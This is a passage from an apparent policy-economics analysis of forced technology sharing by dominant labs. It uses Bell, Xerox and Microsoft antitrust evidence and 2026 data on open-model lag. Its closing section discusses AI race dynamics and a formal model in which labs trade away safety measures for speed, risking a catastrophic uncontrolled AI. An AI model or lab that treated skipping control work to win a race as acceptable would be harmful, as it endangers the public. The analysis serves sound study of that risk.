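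The concentration claim depends on whether the extra research lasts once profits disappoint. In the Microsoft case it seems to have lasted. When Thatchenkery and Katila extend the period to ten years after the settlement, patenting in the affected markets is still more than twice what they would otherwise expect, and they can no longer distinguish the fall in profits from zero. But they chose companies that had survived at least the first few years, so their sample would exclude a firm that spent its last money on a patent in 2002 and then closed.

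## What happens to the dominant lab's own research

The concentration claim assumes that a dominant lab does its research because it expects to be the only one to profit from the results, and that it would do much less if it had to share them. Economists have argued for decades about whether a monopolist behaves this way.

### What economic theory predicts

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with some market power were responsible for much of the progress in living standards. A company that expects a temporary monopoly has more reason to pay for research, and a large one can spread the cost over more sales. Schumpeter also thought large companies could finance research more easily, but Shapiro considers this less important now that inventors can raise venture capital (*Competition and Innovation*, 2012).

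Kenneth Arrow made the opposite argument in 1962. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its telephones, and a better telephone would earn $130 million a year but replace the old one. The monopolist would gain only $30 million a year by inventing it, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $130 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Watzinger and Schnitzer think it explains why AT&T kept its answering machine secret.

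Arrow's monopolist faces no rivals. But if a newcomer is about to launch the better telephone, the monopolist may also lose its existing $100 million, which gives it good reason to invent the telephone first. So opening a market can make the leader do more research.

Shapiro argues that Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible. Research is profitable when a company can win or keep customers by offering something better, and when it can benefit enough from its work before others copy it. Forced sharing usually strengthens the first incentive and weakens the second, so we can't tell from theory alone whether the leader's research will rise or fall.

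Philippe Aghion and co-authors built a model that contains both effects. Two companies compete in each industry, and either they are level or one leads. Tougher competition lowers the profits of level companies, which gives them more reason to do research that would put them ahead. But it gives a company that has fallen behind less reason to catch up, because drawing level would only put it in a fiercely competitive market. More competition therefore increases research where competition is weak, because most companies there are level, and reduces it where competition is already fierce, because most industries there have a leader and a follower with little reason to catch up. A graph of research against competition looks like an upside-down U. A sheltered monopolist such as Bell seems to be on the rising side, although the model describes pairs of rivals, not regulated monopolies.

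Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit's model gives the concentration claim more support. In the model, licensing helps followers but shortens the time the leader profits from its lead. The best policy protects companies that are far ahead more strongly than those that are only just ahead, so companies with a small lead work harder to earn the stronger protection. A government that takes technology from whoever gets furthest ahead would weaken that incentive for everyone.

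A dominant company may also handle a new technology badly even when it wants to pursue it. Bresnahan and colleagues point out that old and new divisions have to share some assets, such as the company's reputation for reliability, even if they need different things from those assets. Microsoft set up an Internet group that grew to more than 4,000 engineers, then folded it back into the existing organisation after conflicts of this kind. Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that a dominant company alone is unlikely to match the variety of approaches that a market produces.

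### Bell after the 1956 decree

After the decree, Bell built less on the patents it had released. Watzinger and colleagues compare how often Bell's new patents cited its old ones with how often other patent owners cited their own. Bell made 0.006 fewer self-citations per patent a year than expected from this comparison, a drop of nearly a third from the expected rate of about 0.019. That loss was much smaller than the 0.020 citations that other companies added.

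Even this drop depends on measuring the change in absolute rather than percentage terms. Before the decree, Bell cited its own patents about twice as often as the comparison owners cited theirs (0.029 against 0.015 a year). Bell's rate then fell by a little over half, to 0.013, while the comparison owners' rate fell by two-thirds, to 0.005.

Bell's total patenting also stayed close to what one would expect without the decree. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that level by assuming Bell would have kept its 1946 to 1948 share of patents in each technology. Bell actually patented slightly less than this estimate. Its patenting also grew at the low end of the range for similar companies, and much more slowly than General Electric's.

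AT&T's annual reports show research spending at a steady 0.5% of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, though Watzinger and colleagues do not know whether those accounts include all of Bell Labs and Western Electric. Staff numbers are easier to interpret:

| | 1950 | 1955 | 1960 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System operating revenue ($ billion) | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Bell Labs staff | 6,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
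| Staff per $1 million of revenue | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Bell Labs kept growing after the decree, but its growth slowed from 11% a year between 1950 and 1955 to about 4% a year between 1955 and 1965. The decree may have contributed to the slowdown. But the Korean War had brought it extra military work in the early 1950s, and rising wages would also have reduced the number of staff per dollar of revenue.

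The clearest change was that Bell's research shifted toward telephone equipment, which accounted for a growing share of its patents. The clause that kept Bell out of other industries probably caused this, since a company that can't sell measuring instruments has little reason to develop them. An order that only required licensing would not necessarily narrow a lab's research in this way.

### One-time and expected sharing

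Bell had already done and paid for the research behind the patents it released in 1956, so the release could not discourage that research. A lab's incentive to do new research depends on whether it expects to have to share the results.

Suppose that a project costs *C* and would earn *V* if the lab kept the results to itself. The lab thinks there is a probability *q* that a government will make it share, in which case it would keep only a fraction *k* of the profit. The project is worth doing if

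*V* × (1 − *q* × (1 − *k*)) > *C*.

A lab might consider a project that costs $60 million and whose revenue would be halved by forced sharing. If the project would bring in $100 million without sharing, the lab should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of forced sharing is above 80%. If it would bring in only $70 million, a chance above 29% is enough to stop it. So as forced sharing becomes more likely, the lab first drops the projects that were barely worth doing.

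Bell had little to fear from future sharing, because it could still charge royalties on later patents. Regulators also let it earn a set return on its investment, so telephone subscribers in effect paid for its research. The decree was therefore a weak test of the concentration claim.

Other companies might have taken the decree as a warning. That week, the *Wall Street Journal* predicted that "new ideas and new inventions may be lost". The fear was reasonable because such orders were common. Scherer and Watal (2014), in *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property*, count 107 licensing decrees between 1941 and January 1959, covering 40,000 to 50,000 patents.

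The editorial prompted nine Harvard Business School students to interview companies, including some under decrees. The companies said compulsory licensing had hardly affected their research. They cared more about getting a head start, having established ways to reach customers, and keeping up with rivals. But those under decrees filed fewer patents, especially on manufacturing processes they could keep secret, so counting their patents would overstate any cut in their research.

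Scherer followed this up in 1977 and found that companies under licensing decrees spent more on research, relative to their sales, than rivals without decrees. This is evidence against a large cut in research, but two things weaken it. The government tended to sue companies with strong technology, and those companies may have spent more on research all along. The ratio also rises if a company loses sales to its new licensees and keeps its research budget the same.

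Scherer and Watal report a survey in which British companies said they would cut research spending by 8% on average if they had to license all their patents worldwide at reasonable royalties. In another survey, 100 American companies estimated that they would lose 14% of their innovations without patent protection. The companies were answering hypothetical questions, and those that want strong patents have a reason to exaggerate.

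Drug companies gave much higher figures, 64% in Britain and 60% in the United States. Scherer and Watal attribute this to how cheap drugs are to copy. A drug company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials to show that a molecule is safe and effective, and a rival can then copy it for a few million. In most other industries, a copier has to repeat much of the original research, which takes time as well as money.

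That delay can pay for a lot of research even without a patent. In Jovanovic and Wang's *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (2025), innovators with weak patent protection recover their investment before others catch up. Slowing the spread of an idea to give them more time makes society worse off in the model. A patent licence leaves much of the delay in place. An order to hand over know-how as well would shorten it, and so is likely to discourage research more.

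### Xerox and the German chemical companies

Xerox faced a harsher order than Bell. It had about 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers and refused to license its patents to anyone who wanted to make them. In 1975 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023), Xerox had to license its copier patents, including any it would receive up to 1981, to anyone for at most 1.5% of the licensee's revenue. So Xerox knew that for several years its competitors could use whatever it invented.

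Xerox's patenting fell by only about 16 patents a year compared with a weighted average of Siemens, Bell and Westinghouse, or about 30 a year without Bell. Mamrak regards this as an upper limit on the loss of research, because Xerox had less reason to patent inventions it would have to license. But these figures measure the change from the years before 1973. Xerox's patenting jumped by about two-thirds in 1973, just after the government's complaint, and nobody knows why. The fall would be larger if measured from that higher level.

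Other companies, nearly all of them Japanese, gained about 160 patents a year in the affected technologies. Mamrak concludes that the order increased innovation overall. That is the most likely reading, but given the standard error, the gain could be anywhere from close to zero to more than 300 patents a year, so Xerox's loss could have been as large as the others' gain.

Xerox's own managers thought the monopoly had made the company complacent. Scherer and Watal quote the memoirs of David Kearns, a later chief executive, who recalled that Xerox used to judge new copiers against the specifications of its older ones. In 1977 his predecessor told managers that rivals had "out-marketed, out-engineered, outwitted" the company in major parts of its market, and Xerox stepped up its work on better products. This fits Arrow's argument about a monopolist that suddenly faces a threat, though a chief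 executive credited with a recovery has a reason to make the earlier years look bad.

*Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that German invention rose 28% after the American confiscations of the First World War. According to the Cato Institute's summary, the average company had filed 0.46 patents per field a year until 1918, and in fields with licensing this rose by 91%. The increase was largest where there had been little competition, as the upside-down U would predict.

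Some of this increase came from new inventors, who had lost nothing. But a Hoover Institution summary of an earlier draft reports that companies whose patents the Americans had licensed also began to patent more in those fields. This is direct evidence against the idea that a company gives up on a field once it has to share its technology. However, the confiscation applied to their American patents, so these companies could still profit from exclusive rights at home.

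### Bell after the 1984 breakup

The breakup threatened Bell's research more than the 1956 decree had. Western Electric could no longer count on the operating companies to buy its products, and Bell Labs lost its close contact with the engineers who ran the local networks.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate the effect by comparing Bell with a mix of companies whose combined patenting matched Bell's up to 1981. The best match is 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. From 1982 to 1990, Bell's successor companies filed 107 fewer patents a year than this mix (interval 67 to 148), a shortfall equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average of about 450 a year. A related statistical method gives a shortfall of 196 a year, or about 44%.

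Comparing Bell with IBM may make Bell look worse than it should. The government dropped its suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, and IBM may have patented more freely once it no longer faced a breakup. If so, part of the gap between the two companies comes from the end of the IBM suit.

The loss seems to have fallen on Bell's less important patents. By Watzinger and Schnitzer's count, Bell had filed about 42 patents a year that ranked in the top 10% by later citations in their field and year. After the breakup, its successors filed about 16 more of these than a similar stand-in would predict. They take this as a sign that the replacement effect had held Bell back. Another possible reason for the increase is that the 1982 settlement lifted the ban on entering other industries, so Bell could make money from inventions in computing.

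Ranking patents by how much the owner's share price rose when they came out gives the opposite result, with Bell's successors having between 22 and 42 fewer top patents a year. Citation counts may overstate the quality of Bell's patents after the breakup, because more inventors were working in telecommunications and could cite them. Share prices may understate it, because an equally good invention earns less for its owner when competitors can enter the market. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Bell's most useful research for later inventors continued, but poor evidence that its most profitable research did.

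### The fate of Bell Labs' basic research

Many people worried more about Bell Labs' basic science than about its patent count. In the first few years after the breakup, the science seemed safe. Watzinger and Schnitzer quote a January 1989 magazine article reporting that AT&T's research budget had grown from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, not adjusted for inflation, and that about a tenth of the Labs' budget still went to basic research. Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, said that the Labs' ideas were becoming products about 30% faster.

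Watzinger and Schnitzer also count four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards (the main prize in computer science) for work done at Bell Labs from 1982 to 1990. The prizes show that the laboratory was still excellent, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the breakup. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui, for example, published their prize-winning discovery about electrons in strong magnetic fields in 1982, before the breakup took effect. Scientists whom Bell had hired before the breakup could also go on doing good work for years afterward.

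Bell Labs later fared worse. In 1996 AT&T put its equipment business and most of Bell Labs into a new company, Lucent, which shrank drastically when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company pulled out of basic physics research.

The breakup probably contributed to this decline. An equipment maker with competitors can't make telephone subscribers pay for basic science, as Bell had done. But AT&T chose to create Lucent twelve years after the breakup, and other American companies also cut back their central laboratories in these decades without any court order. A study that ends in 1990 would miss most of the damage, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of it the breakup caused.

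### How much others must gain to make up for the loss

If a lab that produces a share *s* of a field's output loses a fraction *d* of its own output, everyone else's output must grow by *s* × *d* / (1 − *s*) for the field to break even.

Watzinger and Schnitzer's averages for 1974 to 1981 give Bell 4.59 of every 70.95 American patents in its own fields, or about 6.5%. With a fall of 24%, the others needed to grow by

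0.065 × 0.24 / 0.935 ≈ 1.7%.

They actually grew by 20.8%, with an interval of 7.7% to 34.0%. Watzinger and Schnitzer do not make this calculation, and it is rough, but the margin is wide. The table shows the same calculation for labs with a larger share, using both estimates of how far Bell's patenting fell.

| Lab's share of the field | Growth needed if its output falls by 24% | Growth needed if its output falls by 44% |
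|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (Bell) | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 6% | 11% |
| 50% | 24% | 44% |
| 80% | 96% | 176% |

If others' output grows by 20.8%, as in the 1984 response, and the dominant lab's output falls by 24%, the gain covers the loss only if the lab makes less than about 46% of the field's inventions. If the lab's output falls by 44%, the limit is about 32%. Both limits assume that the percentages would stay the same for a more dominant lab, which they might not. Outsiders who make only a fifth of a field's inventions might easily double their output because it is so small, or they might lack the people and skills to do so.

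Bell's share was so low because thousands of other inventors held patents in the same fields. Bell was therefore much less dominant as a research lab than as a telephone company, which is the main reason the field could absorb the loss so easily.

The rule's biggest weakness is that it counts all patents equally. If the average Bell patent was worth five of anyone else's, Bell's share of the field's value was about 26%, and patenting by others had to grow by about 8% to break even. Bell's patents would have to be worth 12 or 13 times the average to cancel the estimated gain, or about five times if the true gain was at the low end of its interval.

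Averages may also be the wrong measure. The transistor was probably worth more than all of Bell's ordinary patents combined. If the breakup prevented even one invention of that importance, the field may have lost more than it gained, and the loss would not appear in the patent records.

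## Which features of the old cases AI labs share

Each historical measure has a rough equivalent in AI, but the equivalent would often give other companies something different from what Bell's or IBM's competitors received.

| Historical measure | What others gained | Nearest equivalent in AI | How the equivalent differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free patent licences (Bell, 1956) | Permission | Published methods or released weights | Weights are a working product; a licence is only permission |
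| Transistor licences and symposium (Bell, 1952) | Permission and know-how | Teaching outsiders how to train large models | Learners also need a great deal of computing power |
| Separate software prices (IBM, 1969) and open interfaces (Microsoft, 2001) | A better chance with customers | Equal terms for companies that build on a lab's models | Those companies can usually choose among several labs |
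| Breakup (Bell, 1984) | Access to captive buyers | Separating models from cloud computing or applications | Few buyers are captive |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. That is more than a patent licence gives, because an engineer with a Bell licence still had to build the device. But releasing weights is also a bit like selling transistors cheaply without teaching anyone to make them, because weights don't show how to train a better model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

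Google is the closest match to Bell for a breakup, because it has built its Gemini models into its search engine, Gmail and Maps. If a court separated the models from these products, Gmail's owner could buy from whichever lab had the best model, much as the telephone companies could choose their switches after 1984. Breaking up a lab whose customers can already go elsewhere would give fewer buyers a new choice.

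Policy analysts already apply the Bell cases to AI. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, which Lawrence wrote as policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, compares applications that run on AI models with telephones that plugged into Bell's network. It suggests that standard interfaces could keep applications competitive even if few companies make models. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) cites the 1956 decree in support of a more competitive AI industry. Both papers say the decree made all of Bell's patents free, but it covered only existing patents in this way. An order to give away all future AI methods would be much harsher than the decree economists have studied.

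### How far behind open models are

A lot of AI technology already spreads without anyone ordering labs to share it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models lagged behind publicly available closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, on 3 December 2026. Raschka looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of several tests. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

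The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's other examples were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

An average over several months avoids this problem. The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. However, it counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model's score was higher by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. The longer figure fits Epoch's other results better. The average gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, and the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

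The lag also depends on the skill, and Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides this. For carrying out cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index in October and found a lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of spatial reasoning based on photographs of furniture assembly.

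Open models may also look better on public tests than they are. Epoch says they tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

### Is the lead growing?

The public record gives little support to the claim that the frontier is pulling away from everyone else. Epoch put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and at four months in early 2026. Raschka's figure for December 2026 is about three months, though on a different index.

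But the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays steady. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about 159 on Epoch's index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If these two models are a fair guide, the frontier rose 15 points in under seven months, about twice the earlier pace. At the new pace, a model three months behind would trail by about 7 points, compared with 3.5 at the old one. The measured gap has not clearly grown so far. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, and Mozilla found a gap of 5 on 1 September.

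All these figures compare publicly available models. Epoch notes that leading labs do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. If, hypothetically, a lab had its best model for three months before releasing it, an open model that seemed three months behind would be six months behind. Developers of open models hold things back too. In July 2026, AISI was still waiting for the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3. Even so, the true gap is probably larger than the public one, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether it is growing. A lab can also use an unreleased model for its own research, so the hidden part of its lead may be the most useful.

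### Why followers catch up so quickly

This is partly because training gets cheaper. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They compare GPT-4, which cost over $100 million to train, with DeepSeek V3, a better model that cost just over $5 million.

The example makes following a leader look easier than it is. The $5 million leaves out the research that came before the final training run, although Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too. They also say DeepSeek entered the market a year after GPT-4's release, but V3 came out 21 months later. And falling costs can't fully explain how a company stays only a few months behind. If training costs halve every eight months, a company six months behind would still pay 2^(−6/8), or about 59%, of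 what the leader paid.

Some followers use far less than that. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and nearly matched its score, 148 to 150. The computing power needed to reach a given score falls over time, but that could explain the difference only if Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, were off by a factor of five or more.

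Imitation may account for some of the rest. In distillation, a developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) mentions Alpaca, an early open model trained on a closed model's outputs. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without help from the lab that made it. A lab that sells access can't easily prevent this, because a developer collecting answers may look like any other customer.

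People also take know-how with them when they change jobs, as Gordon Teal did when he left Bell for Texas Instruments. In AI, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Vipra and Korinek say the shortage of talented people helps keep new companies out, and they recommend making it easier for such people to move. It is unclear how much of the catching up is due to staff moves and how much to imitation.

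Forced sharing would add less in AI than it did at Bell because so much of the technology spreads anyway. An order to release a new model's weights would mostly give people what they could get from an open model a few months later.

### How AI labs differ from Bell

Patents matter much less to AI labs than secrets and computing power, and some companies already share their AI patents voluntarily. The journalist Steve Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech founded the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) in April 2026. Members may use one another's patents to build and train foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many uses. They pay $25,000 a year and no royalties, so SAIL is not a patent pool in the usual sense. The licence doesn't cover hardware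 or applications.

When Scherer wrote, SAIL's nine members held more than 33,000 relevant patents, 60% of them from IBM. Anthropic, one of the leading developers of AI models, contributed only 0.3%, or about 100. Evidently a lab can reach the frontier with hardly any patents, so a decree like the 1956 one would give such a lab's competitors little. SAIL may save its members some lawsuits, but OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined.

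An order to share know-how would have much more effect, but outsiders would need chips to use it, and companies can't all use the same chip at once as they can a published method. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A shortage of computing power would therefore limit how much others gain from sharing, though it would not necessarily stop them from staying close behind, as Moonshot has shown.

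Forced sharing would also threaten an AI lab's sales more than the 1956 decree threatened Bell's. Bell had no sales to lose outside telephony, but a general-purpose AI model can help with medicine, law and programming, and its maker may want to sell in all three fields. An open copy would compete with the original in nearly every market, which makes the lab more likely to cut its research.

AI labs also fund research differently from Bell, which could rely on its telephone subscribers. The labs raise money from investors who hope for large profits later. Goldstein and Salib cite February 2026 funding rounds of $110 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic, and say that frontier AI companies were operating at a significant loss.

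Those investors invested even though open models were catching up within months. They may think a short lead is profitable enough, in which case labs could share older models without losing much funding. Or they may be betting that one lab will eventually gain a lasting lead, in which case even a small risk of forced sharing could deter them. The concentration claim is much stronger in the second case.

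Several labs compete at the AI frontier, whereas Bell had almost no competitors in telephony. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close to the frontier. If one lab cuts its research, others can continue the work. But these labs already have strong reasons to innovate, so opening the market further would probably spur less innovation than it did in telephony. On the upside-down U described earlier, AI may be close to the point where more competition reduces research.

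AI models also age much faster than patents, so the timing of an order to share them would matter a great deal. The average Bell patent in the study of the 1956 decree still had about four years left. Suppose a new AI model earns extra profit evenly over four months, until an open model matches it. An order to release its weights after one month would take away three-quarters of that profit. An order to release them after four months would take away none of it, but would give others little they didn't already have.

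### Does frontier AI tend towards monopoly?

Vipra and Korinek argued early on that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than two. Training a model costs a lot, but answering one more question with it costs very little. If training costs *F* and each answer costs *c*, one company can supply *Q* answers for *F* + *cQ*. Two companies that each train a model spend 2*F* + *cQ* for the same number. Vipra and Korinek add that a company with more users gets more data to improve its model, which attracts still more users.

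Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models and $13 billion in revenue for 2025. On these figures, one company would spend $6 billion and two would spend $7 billion between them, or 17% more. One company is still cheaper, but revenue would easily cover the duplicated training.

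However, the $1 billion covers only one training run. If research and failed experiments raised the fixed cost to $10 billion (an invented figure), two companies would together spend $25 billion, while one would spend $15 billion. Labs can also raise their research budgets as the market grows, so a bigger market does not guarantee room for more labs.

Goldstein and Salib are more convincing about user data. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct answers. This requires good problems more than millions of users. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. They also argue that customers will keep paying for more than one model if each is better at different things.

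Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib accept that only about four companies compete at it, so they mainly disagree about whether those few companies can keep high profits for long. So far the evidence favours Goldstein and Salib, since the lead has changed hands several times and open models catch up quickly. But Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated, so labs could compete hard with one another while all depending on the same few suppliers.

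Vipra and Korinek think governments may need to regulate the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and access. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster, because nobody can predict which line of research will succeed and regulators would end up choosing. They would do nothing for now. They think a few months of high profits reward the leader, and then fast followers force it to innovate again. This is a mild version of the concentration claim, in which labs need some exclusivity but not for long. Corrigan would act sooner, because he expects large technology companies to use their control of computing, data, models and distribution to hold back newcomers.

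### Equal terms for companies that build on models

Several current proposals would regulate how a lab treats its business customers without making it share its secrets. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy it. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), the latter a former chairman of the FCC, the American telephone regulator, see this as an abuse of power by a supplier that also sells its own coding tool. They want to bar model providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for being competitors, and using customers' data to copy their products. They cite similar duties that governments placed on railroads and telephone companies.

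Unlike a telephone manufacturer in the 1950s, Windsurf lost a supplier rather than its customers, and other labs also sold models for coding. But switching can be difficult for a company that has designed its product around one model, and people may be less willing to start such companies if a lab can cut them off at any time.

A ban on refusing service would not be enough, because a lab can make a competitor's product worse in ways that are hard to see. It can answer the competitor's requests more slowly, reject more of them or hold back new features. Bell's protective devices had a similar effect on other companies' telephones. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose a set of duties that they call Neutral Inference (inference means running a trained model). A provider would have to:

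- give outside companies the same quality of service as its own products;
- keep records that show how its AI chooses between its own tools and other companies' tools;
- offer similar customers similar terms.

These duties would apply only where a provider competes with its customers, can discriminate against them, and would be hard for them to replace. An auditor would compare requests of the same kind, from the same region and at the same service level. Suppose that over a week, a lab's own coding assistant gets 95% of its answers within 2 seconds, and a competitor's gets 95% within 2.4 seconds. That 20% difference exceeds the threshold of about 15% that Besanson and Celani suggest, so the auditor would ask for an explanation. The lab might have a good one, for instance that its own product runs closer to its servers.

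The breakup of Bell and the Microsoft settlement suggest that rules like these could lead companies that build applications to invent more. They are weaker evidence on whether the models themselves would improve faster. Equal terms would not give anyone the know-how to train a model, and would not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research. A lab that could no longer favour its own applications might also earn less from them and have less to spend on its next model.

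Neither the United States nor the European Union seems close to imposing such duties under its existing competition rules. Besanson and Celani, citing the *Trinko* decision, acknowledge that American courts are reluctant to order companies to deal with competitors. The European Union already bans some large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend those rules to generative AI.

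### Sharing by one lab or by several

The result of the break-even rule from the previous section depends heavily on how many labs have to share. Nobody has a good measure of each lab's share of frontier work, so the table assumes that the leading lab does 30% of it and the top three together do 90%. It also assumes that forced sharing cuts a lab's output by 24%, the main estimate for Bell after 1984.

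| Who must share | Assumed share of frontier work | Growth needed from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab | 30% | 0.30 × 0.24 / 0.70 ≈ 10% |
| The top three labs | 90% | 0.90 × 0.24 / 0.10 = 216% |

After the Bell breakup, other inventors' patenting grew by 20.8%. The same growth in AI would make up for a fall of almost half in the leading lab's output. If all three labs had to share, it would make up for a fall of only about 2% in their output.

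Both results need some adjustment. When only the leader shares, the other two frontier labs account for 60 of the remaining 70 percentage points. They may already know much of what the leader knows, so growth of 20.8% is probably too much to expect from them. When all three share, the rule is too pessimistic, because each lab loses some exclusivity but can also use the other two labs' work, which could offset part of the 24% fall. The patent pools of the 1930s are a reason not to count on this, since patenting declined in those industries after competitors agreed to share.

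## Whether sharing makes labs race more or less

The economists who studied Bell, IBM and Microsoft counted faster invention as a gain. From a safety perspective, faster progress in AI may be harmful because it leaves less time to work out how to control more capable models before they are built. If the concentration claim is right and forced sharing slows the frontier down, that is a safety reason to favour sharing. If AI instead responds as telecommunications did after 1984, sharing could bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

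Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that a rule that made everyone publish would help safety researchers less than it helped others, because they would probably publish most of their work anyway. He cannot tell whether such a rule would speed up AI overall, because it would weaken the incentive to invest but also reduce duplicated work. He expects the effect on speed to be modest, and worries more about how close the competition would become.

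Competing labs may feel pressure to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead, a problem known as race dynamics. Forced sharing could increase this pressure by shrinking the leader's lead, or reduce it by making winning less valuable.

### A shorter lead and a smaller prize

The further ahead a lab is, the longer it can work on safety without being passed. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the AI works. A lab six months ahead could finish that work without losing its lead to a rival, while a lab two months ahead would have to skip most of it or let someone else pass, possibly someone less careful. A larger lead also gives a lab more room to adopt safety measures that make its model slower or less capable.

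Sharing also lets more labs get near the frontier, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is reckless. Suppose each lab independently has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three labs (1 − 0.9³) and 65% with ten.

However, a lead only gives a lab the chance to be careful. The lab may prefer to use the time to get further ahead.

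The size of the prize affects whether labs want to cut safety. If winning is worth 80 to a lab, and cutting safety adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning, the expected gain from cutting safety is 8. If sharing reduces the prize to 40, the expected gain falls to 4. A lab that expects to lose 6 by cutting safety would cut it in the first case but not in the second.

But the two effects interact, because a small saving of time is more likely to decide who wins when labs are close together. If cutting safety after the sharing adds 20 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning, the temptation to cut it is 40 × 0.20 = 8, the same as before.

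A government could also shrink the prize without shortening the lead. Bostrom suggests that labs could own stock in one another. If each of two labs owned 30% of the other, the winner would keep 56 of the 80 and the loser would get 24. Winning would then be worth only 32 more than losing, and the temptation would fall to 3.2 without either lab sharing its technology. Competition authorities might well object, though.

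Open models are only about three months behind, so a leading lab has little lead to lose from forced sharing. Even without it, the lab can't pause for long and stay ahead unless it has something much better in reserve.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines the lead and the prize in a simple model. Several teams race once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

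In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is what they call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team must set its safety lower than the leader's by at least Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking gives the second team a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore holds back as long as

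*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, without tempting the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, that level is 0.3. If sharing halves the lead, safety falls to 0.15. If it also halves the enmity, safety returns to 0.3. In this model, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If the teams are level, safety falls to zero unless there is no enmity.

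Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the danger depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table uses their formulas with *µ* = 1, so abandoning safety can give a team as large an advantage as the most capable team has over the least capable.

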